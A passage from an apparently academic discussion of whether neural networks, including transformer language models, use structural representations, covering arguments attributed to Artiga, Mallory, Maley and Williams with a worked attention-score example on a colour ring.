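| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Neurons that signal "same object" by firing in step | No |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | Insects comparing a remembered view with the present one | No |
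| The system can use the states offline, without current input | The rat's map of its surroundings | No |

The two loosest readings are too permissive. A bee's learned association between yellow and nectar helps it because it matches a lasting connection in the world. If a child painted the flowers pink, bees that learned to associate pink with nectar would do badly once the paint was gone. The match therefore matters to the bee's success, but a simple association is hardly a clear case of an internal map.

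The stricter readings have the opposite problem. Planning a route through an absent maze looks like representation, but perhaps only because it involves dealing with something absent. Since detectors also depend on structural correspondences, Artiga suspects that the stricter readings' added requirements, rather than the correspondences, explain why such cases look like representation. Those requirements don't seem to belong together either. A body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so a detector can work offline without being like a map.

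A defender of the colour network might appeal to the insects, which find their way back to food by comparing the present scene with a stored snapshot and moving to reduce the difference. An output unit whose weights point at the red prototype also compares the present pattern with something stored, and its score reflects how typical a red the card is. The network does use this relation, but it holds between a card and its category, not between red and purple.

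Artiga accepts that structural correspondences help to explain behaviour, and asks only whether they are what makes a state a representation. O'Brien and Opie could be wrong about that and still be right about why some networks succeed. A network that adds days by rotation would get its sums wrong if two days swapped places on the circle, even though each day would still have its own pattern. By the test for exploitation, that network uses its arrangement, whether or not the arrangement makes its states representations.

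### Different formats in one language model

Mallory suggests in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect one answer for a whole network. Some representations are nominal, like the numbers on football shirts. A language model may give each word in its vocabulary an arbitrary number, and the gap between two of these numbers means nothing. Other representations are analogue, meaning that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. Structural representation also requires an operation that exploits those relations.

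This distinction fits the two rings well. The ring in true hue order is analogue, which helps because noise then leads to small errors. But no operation in the colour network compares one hue with another, so by Mallory's standard the network has no structural representation of hue similarity. Maley rejects the distinction and treats structural representation as simply analogue. Mallory accepts another of Maley's criticisms, that a homomorphism is enough because a system may have two states for the same thing.

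Transformers do have an operation that compares patterns. They keep a pattern for every word in the text, and an attention head scores pairs of them:

score = (Q·x)·(K·y)

Here x and y are the patterns for two words, and Q and K are tables of learned weights. Suppose a text mentions a red scarf, a green hat and purple gloves. Suppose also that the three colours sit on the ring in true hue order and that Q and K leave patterns unchanged. Red scores 0.31 with purple and −0.81 with green. An attention head uses an exponential function to turn scores into attention weights, so it would take about three times as much information from "purple" as from "green". If green and purple swapped places on the ring, the ratio would reverse.

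The patterns for the three words are present at the same time, which also avoids Facchin's objection about timing. However, the relation the head exploits is the score, not the distance in activation space. Stretching the layer and adjusting Q and K to compensate would change the distances without changing any of the scores. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses the similarity of hues should therefore look at the comparisons its heads make, and then intervene on them. Mallory's argument shows that transformers can exploit such relations, but not which ones they do exploit.

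Another question is what the relations correspond to, which Williams (2025) raises in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* for models whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The circle of months resembles the calendar, but it also resembles the word counts that produced it. The circle may only need to match the word counts if the model uses it just to predict which words come next, but it has to get the order of the months right if the model uses it to work out a date.
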